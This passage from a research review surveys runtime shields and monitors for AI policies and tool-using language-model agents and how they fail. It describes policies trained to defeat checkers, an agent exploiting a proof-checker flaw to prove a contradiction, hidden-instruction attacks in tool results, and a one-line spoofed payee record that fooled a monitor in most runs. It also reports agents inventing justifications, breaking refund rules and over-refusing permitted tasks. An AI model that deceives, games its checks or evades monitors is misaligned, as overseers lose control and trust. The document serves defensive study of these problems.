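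*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that any sound set of rules omits infinitely many safe programs. One of its examples is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and does something forbidden if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved, so a strict gatekeeper has to reject it. But a gatekeeper can still work if some checkable set contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and no dangerous one. The verifier for eBPF, a system for extending an operating system's kernel, already works this way, admitting only extensions it can prove safe.

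In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of those he could classify were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. He then generated programs designed to defeat particular checkers. Each program got its checker's verdict on itself and did the opposite. Every checker that took less than the full time limit was wrong about the program designed to defeat it. Ordinary programs rarely defeat a checker, but a capable policy trained against one might learn to produce programs that do.

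If the checker is sound, however, this doesn't let the policy do anything dangerous, because the checker rejects whatever it can't prove safe. But it also rejects some safe programs, which makes the policy less useful. With the crudest rule, which admits a machine only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it, Pérez-Acle could admit 72% of the safe machines with three states but only 47% of those with five. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricting programs this way would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change. That may be true, but their theorem doesn't settle how much useful work a contained AI could do.

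A shield that checks actions one at a time avoids the halting problem in another way, because it never has to predict what the policy's program will do. Kang and Kim note that the proof must then be about the monitor instead of the program inside it.

There are also hardness results for filters on language models. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filtering harmful prompts or outputs from outside the model faces serious computational barriers. Such results are a reason not to rely on an external filter for open-ended conversation. They don't apply in the same way to a gatekeeper that accepts only answers with proofs, when rejecting everything else is acceptable.

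All of this assumes that the checker has no bugs, and capable AI is good at finding bugs. Kang and Kim report that recent versions of Lean fixed several flaws that AI systems had helped find in its kernel, which checks proofs. An OpenAI agent found two ways to use one of these flaws to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including "this program is safe". For a gatekeeper, this is a more practical worry than undecidability. The best defence is to confirm every proof with a second, independently written checker, so that a policy would need to defeat both.

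### Measuring the effect of capability

It remains uncertain how quickly the real violation rate rises as policies improve. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran a similar experiment on flawed rewards, varying the capability of learners in four environments, for example by changing network size and training length. The more capable learners often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, and this drop was hard to predict from the results of weaker learners.

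Researchers could do the same with shields by building one imperfect shield, keeping it fixed, training increasingly capable policies behind it, and counting violations in an environment that contains what the model leaves out. Telling a 1% violation rate from a 2% rate would take about 2,300 runs of each policy. Half of the policies should be trained with a reward that favours the flawed part of the model and half with one that doesn't, to separate the effect of capability from that of the reward.

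If violations levelled off well below the worst case as policies became more capable, operators could apply their existing field records to a new policy with a modest safety margin. If violations kept rising or jumped at some threshold, every new policy would need its own records, and the claim that a shield makes the policy's capability irrelevant would hold in theory but not in practice.

The researchers should also train some policies to cause violations. On the cliff, such a policy would go straight to position 2 and reveal the 63% risk before any ordinary policy had learned to stand there. In a realistic system, the search would be only as good as the policy doing it, so they would have to repeat it whenever a much more capable policy became available.

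## Do shields work for language-model agents?

The policies in most shielding experiments steer robots, vehicles or game characters, and they choose from a short list of actions. A language-model agent is harder to shield because it acts entirely by writing text. It is a language model connected to software tools, such as functions that look up orders or send emails. Some of its text goes to people, and the rest consists of tool calls, which ordinary software reads and executes. Researchers have put most of their shields on the tool calls.

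### Why shields check tool calls

To refund a customer, an agent writes something like `issue_refund(order="A17", amount=40)`. The call names one tool and gives arguments of known types. The software that runs the agent can log the call and hold it until a check finishes. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that an agent's reasoning affects outside systems only through such calls. Messages to people are much harder to check, because the same false promise can be worded in countless ways and no small automaton can determine whether an email misleads its reader.

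The advantage shrinks when a tool is very general. Using a tool that runs any command is still a single typed call, but the argument can be a whole program, so a rule about named tools barely restricts what that program does.

### From a written rule to a blocked call

Suppose a shop's rule is "verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund". An engineer first picks two events that a monitor can observe. Let *verified* mean that an identity check has just succeeded, and *refund* that the agent calls the refund tool. The rule is then

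$(\neg\mathit{refund}\ \,U\ \,\mathit{verified})\ \vee\ G\,\neg\mathit{refund}$

In words, there is no refund until a check succeeds, or there is never a refund. The second half covers customers who only ask about opening hours and never need a check. A standard algorithm turns the formula into an automaton with an error state and two ordinary ones:

| Current state | Check succeeds | Refund | Any other call |
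|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | move to "verified" | error | stay |
| Verified | stay | stay | stay |

If the agent proposes a refund before running the identity check, the monitor blocks the call because it leads to the error state. Xiao and colleagues' system can also redirect the call to a safe alternative or refer it to a person. The system sends the agent a message that identifies the broken rule and, where possible, the missing step. The agent can then run the identity check. If the check succeeds, the automaton moves to "verified" and the same refund goes through.

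This formula doesn't specify whose identity the agent must check, so a fraudster could verify her own identity and then ask for a refund on somebody else's order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Agent-C whose rules can close such loopholes. The agent may open an order only if an earlier lookup found the user and that user owns the order.

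Another rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money there, although its instructions contained the rule. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

### What the main systems enforce

AgentSpec and Progent, both from 2025, rely on explicit rules. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response such as blocking the call, and the condition can refer to earlier calls and their results. Progent's rules set which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. They depend only on the current call, though a language model can rewrite them as the task proceeds.

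Agent-C adds rules about the order of tool calls and enforces them while the agent is still writing. If the model's token probabilities are accessible, Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of a call and have the model rewrite it. With a closed commercial model, it has to prompt the model again from the beginning. In tests with the small open model Qwen3-8B, discarding only the faulty part cut the text the model had to write by 40% to 54%.

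Xiao and colleagues express rules as contracts. Each contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee the agent must keep, so an operator can distinguish a faulty outside service from a misbehaving agent.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from entire manuals, such as a company's rules for business travel. A group of language-model agents translates the manual into LTL and separate constraints on arguments. The resulting shield tracks unfinished duties and normally blocks the agent from ending the task while any remain. It also suggests a permitted next call.

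One test by MENTOR's developers shows why suggestions help. A user asks for business class on a short flight without giving an urgent reason, so the manual allows only economy. Unshielded agents often invented an urgent reason. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and five runs ended with no flight. MENTOR blocked the booking and suggested the same flight in economy. In another test, DynaGuard, which has a language model judge every call, blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups. These comparisons are weaker evidence than an independent test because MENTOR's developers ran them.

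### Checking a step or looking ahead

Many of these systems are called shields, but most of them only check the current step. Suppose an agent must never charge a customer who doesn't get a seat. Charging the card and reserving the seat are separate calls, and the flight may fill up at any moment. If the agent proposes to charge the card first, three kinds of check give different assurances:

- A step-by-step check lets the charge through, because it hasn't broken the rule yet.
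- A check for some compliant continuation also lets it through, because the reservation could still succeed.
- A look-ahead shield treats "the flight fills up" as a possible move by the environment, so it makes the agent reserve the seat first.

The robot on the cliff needed a look-ahead shield for the same reason.

Agent-C makes the second kind of check. Its solver looks for a sequence of further calls that would satisfy all the rules, but does not model how the tools will respond. Agent-C's proof of compliance covers sessions that end normally. If the agent stops before making a required call, Agent-C records an error instead of a normal end.

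Xiao and colleagues' monitor rejects a call that would permanently break a contract. It checks each contract separately, so two contracts could leave an agent with no permitted call. Suppose one requires the next action after a refund to be a log entry, while the other requires it to be an email. The monitor would allow the refund, then reject every call that followed, because none could satisfy both contracts. Xiao and colleagues test beforehand whether all the contracts can hold together, but these two would pass because both hold if the agent never issues a refund.

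MENTOR is the only one of the five that uses an environment model to look ahead. It builds a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses the result. It then marks the calls that break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable.

| System | What it checks | Environment model |
|---|---|---|
| Progent (2025) | The current call and its arguments | None |
| AgentSpec (2025) | The current call, with conditions on earlier ones | None |
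| Agent-C (December 2025) | Whether some continuation could satisfy all the rules | None |
| Contract supervision (September 2026) | Whether any single contract is permanently broken | Assumptions only |
| MENTOR (October 2026) | Whether a call leads to an unavoidable violation | A game over tool results |

MENTOR's model covers only the results that the manual's rules distinguish, such as whether a trip is shorter than 500 kilometres. The game also leaves out call arguments, which MENTOR checks one call at a time, so the look-ahead applies to the order of tools and not to every detail of a call. On its main benchmark, the shield lets the agent finish after 25 calls even if duties remain open.

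### Safety, task success and cost

The table compares agents without and with each system. The measures differ, so it can't rank the systems against each other.

| System and benchmark | Model | Obeyed the rules | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, τ-bench retail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
| Agent-C, τ-bench airline | GPT-5 | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% |
| Contract supervision, SOPBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% → 98% | 91% → 90% |
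| MENTOR, MANTRA airline | GPT-5.4 mini | counted in the next column | 34% → 61% |

Agent-C blocks tool calls that break specified rules. Kamath and colleagues tested it on τ-bench, which simulates customer service with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and translated the benchmark's written rules into Agent-C's language. Conformance is the share of runs in which the agent's tool calls obeyed those rules. 100% conformance therefore shows that the enforcement works, but not that the rules cover every danger.

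The 0% harm figure follows by definition from 100% conformance, because a run counts as harmful only if the agent both breaks the rules and achieves the attacker's goal. Any damage that the rules permit doesn't count. The figure comes from 17 hostile tasks in each domain, and Kamath and colleagues wrote both the tasks and the list of harmful actions for each one.

The hostile tasks posed a real threat, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C achieved the attacker's goal in 29% of the retail tasks and 12% of the airline ones. Agent-C didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks that either commercial model completed within the rules. But with the open model Qwen3-32B, it raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds without any guard to 480.

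**Contract supervision.** Xiao and colleagues tested contracts on 40 tasks from each of SOPBench's seven customer-service domains. Safety is the share of forbidden tasks that the agent doesn't carry out, and success is the share of permitted tasks that it completes. Putting the rules in the agent's instructions raised safety to 94% but cut success to 64%, because the agent refused too many permitted tasks. A second language model acting as judge reached 98% safety but only 24% success. Contracts matched the judge's safety with almost no loss of success, and added 0.135 seconds to a typical task of about two seconds.

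When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, safety with written instructions fell from 94% to 45%, while contracts kept it at 98%. This is good evidence for the shield builders' claim that protection needn't depend on the policy. However, the contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs recorded from 23 models. Almost all the misses were violations the contracts didn't cover, so reading the tool calls more accurately would hardly have helped.

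Anand and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent completes it in all five runs. By this measure, the gains from MENTOR varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26% on retail tasks, while the small open model Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76% on SOPBench's banking tasks. On single runs in another domain, AgentSpec did slightly better than MENTOR with one open model, at 84% against 79%. MENTOR's message-based shield usually added little time. In that same domain, an agent using the small model Gemma 4 took 0.75 seconds per call with the shield, up from 0.64, while Progent's language model raised the figure to about 34 seconds.

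### Attacks that formal monitors missed

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on recordings of agents that other researchers had attacked. In the AgentDojo benchmark, attackers hide instructions in emails and other tool results. In STAC, a chain of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one. The monitor enforced five general rules that required approval before an agent deleted something, disabled a protection, made a payment, sent data out or changed a device's settings.

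The monitor flagged 70% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o and 72% of the 483 STAC chains. But it also flagged 29% of 123 ordinary runs, which is far too many for automatic blocking. In about half of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call.

All 136 STAC chains that the monitor missed ended in actions outside the five rules, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar. Harm that lies in the meaning of a text was even harder to detect. On R-Judge, a third set of recordings that includes many cases of unsafe advice and leaked private information, the monitor flagged only 24% of the unsafe records, and it also flagged 16% of the safe ones.

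Many of the false alarms occur because an AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so the rule "no payment without approval" forbids every payment. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. In τ-bench, however, the user stays in the conversation, and in 52.5% of the recorded runs the user gave permission before the agent changed anything.

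More specific rules worked better. When the monitor flagged only payments to people who hadn't appeared in earlier account data, false alarms on ordinary banking runs fell from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79% to 70%.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo recordings from 22 models. Their contracts would have cut the attack success rate from 18% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks the contracts missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. For example, it may only have given the user a harmful answer. The 5.3% may be optimistic, because the contracts used each task's reference solution to determine which recipients were legitimate, and a real deployment has no such solution. Replays also can't show what an agent would have tried after a block.

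### Who establishes the facts?

A shield's guarantee holds only if the shield observes the state correctly. To enforce the refund rule, for example, the shield has to determine whether the customer is verified. In Agent-C, the tools' developers write functions that look up such facts in the database. Xiao and colleagues apply fixed tests, such as text patterns and counters, to calls and their results. These methods suit facts that a database can record, such as whether a customer is verified. But whether a paragraph is confidential often depends on its meaning, so either somebody has to label it beforehand or a language model has to judge it.

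MENTOR takes the second route for free text. A language model, the labeler, converts the user's request and written tool results into formal facts, which the rest of the shield treats as true. The choice of labeler can greatly affect how often the agent succeeds. In one MANTRA domain, with Qwen3 as the agent, 80% of tasks succeeded in all three runs when GPT-4.1 was the labeler, compared with 2% to 7% when any of five open models was. Without a shield, the same agent passed a stricter five-run test on about a third of the tasks, so using the shield with a bad labeler was worse than using no shield. Further training brought a small open labeler up to 68%. In a retail domain, the choice of labeler made little difference.

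Even a good labeler is a weak point on long tasks. If it is right 99% of the time and a task needs 50 independent labels, the chance that all 50 are right is about 60%. An attacker may also be able to write text that misleads both the agent and the labeler.

A monitor written in ordinary code can still be fooled if it reads text that an attacker can write. The monitor that flagged payments to unknown people treated a name as known if it appeared in the format of an account record. When Kekatos and colleagues added one line in that format, naming the attacker, to each of 403 flagged runs, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of them. They fixed this by making the monitor trust a name only if it came from the response to a lookup that the agent had actually made. The trick then never worked, and the monitor detected as many attacks as before, with no extra false alarms.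 The fix would still fail if the attacker controlled the database itself.

### Where the field stands

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found no system with a formally grounded safety guarantee for a whole task. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. Their main search was in May 2026, so it missed contract supervision and MENTOR, but neither system overturns the finding.

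They also describe a "verifier tax". In one study on τ-bench, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The results for Agent-C, contracts and MENTOR suggest that this tax isn't inevitable, perhaps because all three tell the agent why a call failed. None of this evidence is strong. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims at the lowest level, and note that most studies use fixed or sandboxed tasks.

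The benchmark tasks are often short. In one MANTRA domain, unshielded agents proposed about five calls per task. If a flaw let through a bad call once in every 1,000 calls, it would affect 0.5% of five-call tasks, and a small benchmark would probably miss it. The same flaw would affect 39% of 500-call tasks.

The tests also tend to come from people close to the shield. Anand and colleagues, for example, created both MANTRA and MENTOR. They found that outside benchmarks can be wrong too. In one that has agents register hospital patients, 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 runs scored as successes had the agent entering details that contradicted its own lookups.

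A more convincing test would use open-ended tasks and rules from people with no stake in the result, such as a bank's compliance department. A separate group would decide in advance which outcomes count as harm and keep the list secret, so the score wouldn't depend on the formulas the shield enforces. Agents would work for days with email, a browser and a command line, while attackers who understood the shield tried to misuse the agents. Researchers would run the same agents with no shield, with the rules in their instructions, with step-by-step checks and with look-ahead shields, and compare how many tasks they completed without harm in each condition.

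Researchers should trace every harmful run of a shielded agent to its cause. The cause might be a missing rule, false information, a harmful message or a dead end that the shield didn't foresee, and better synthesis would prevent only the last of these.
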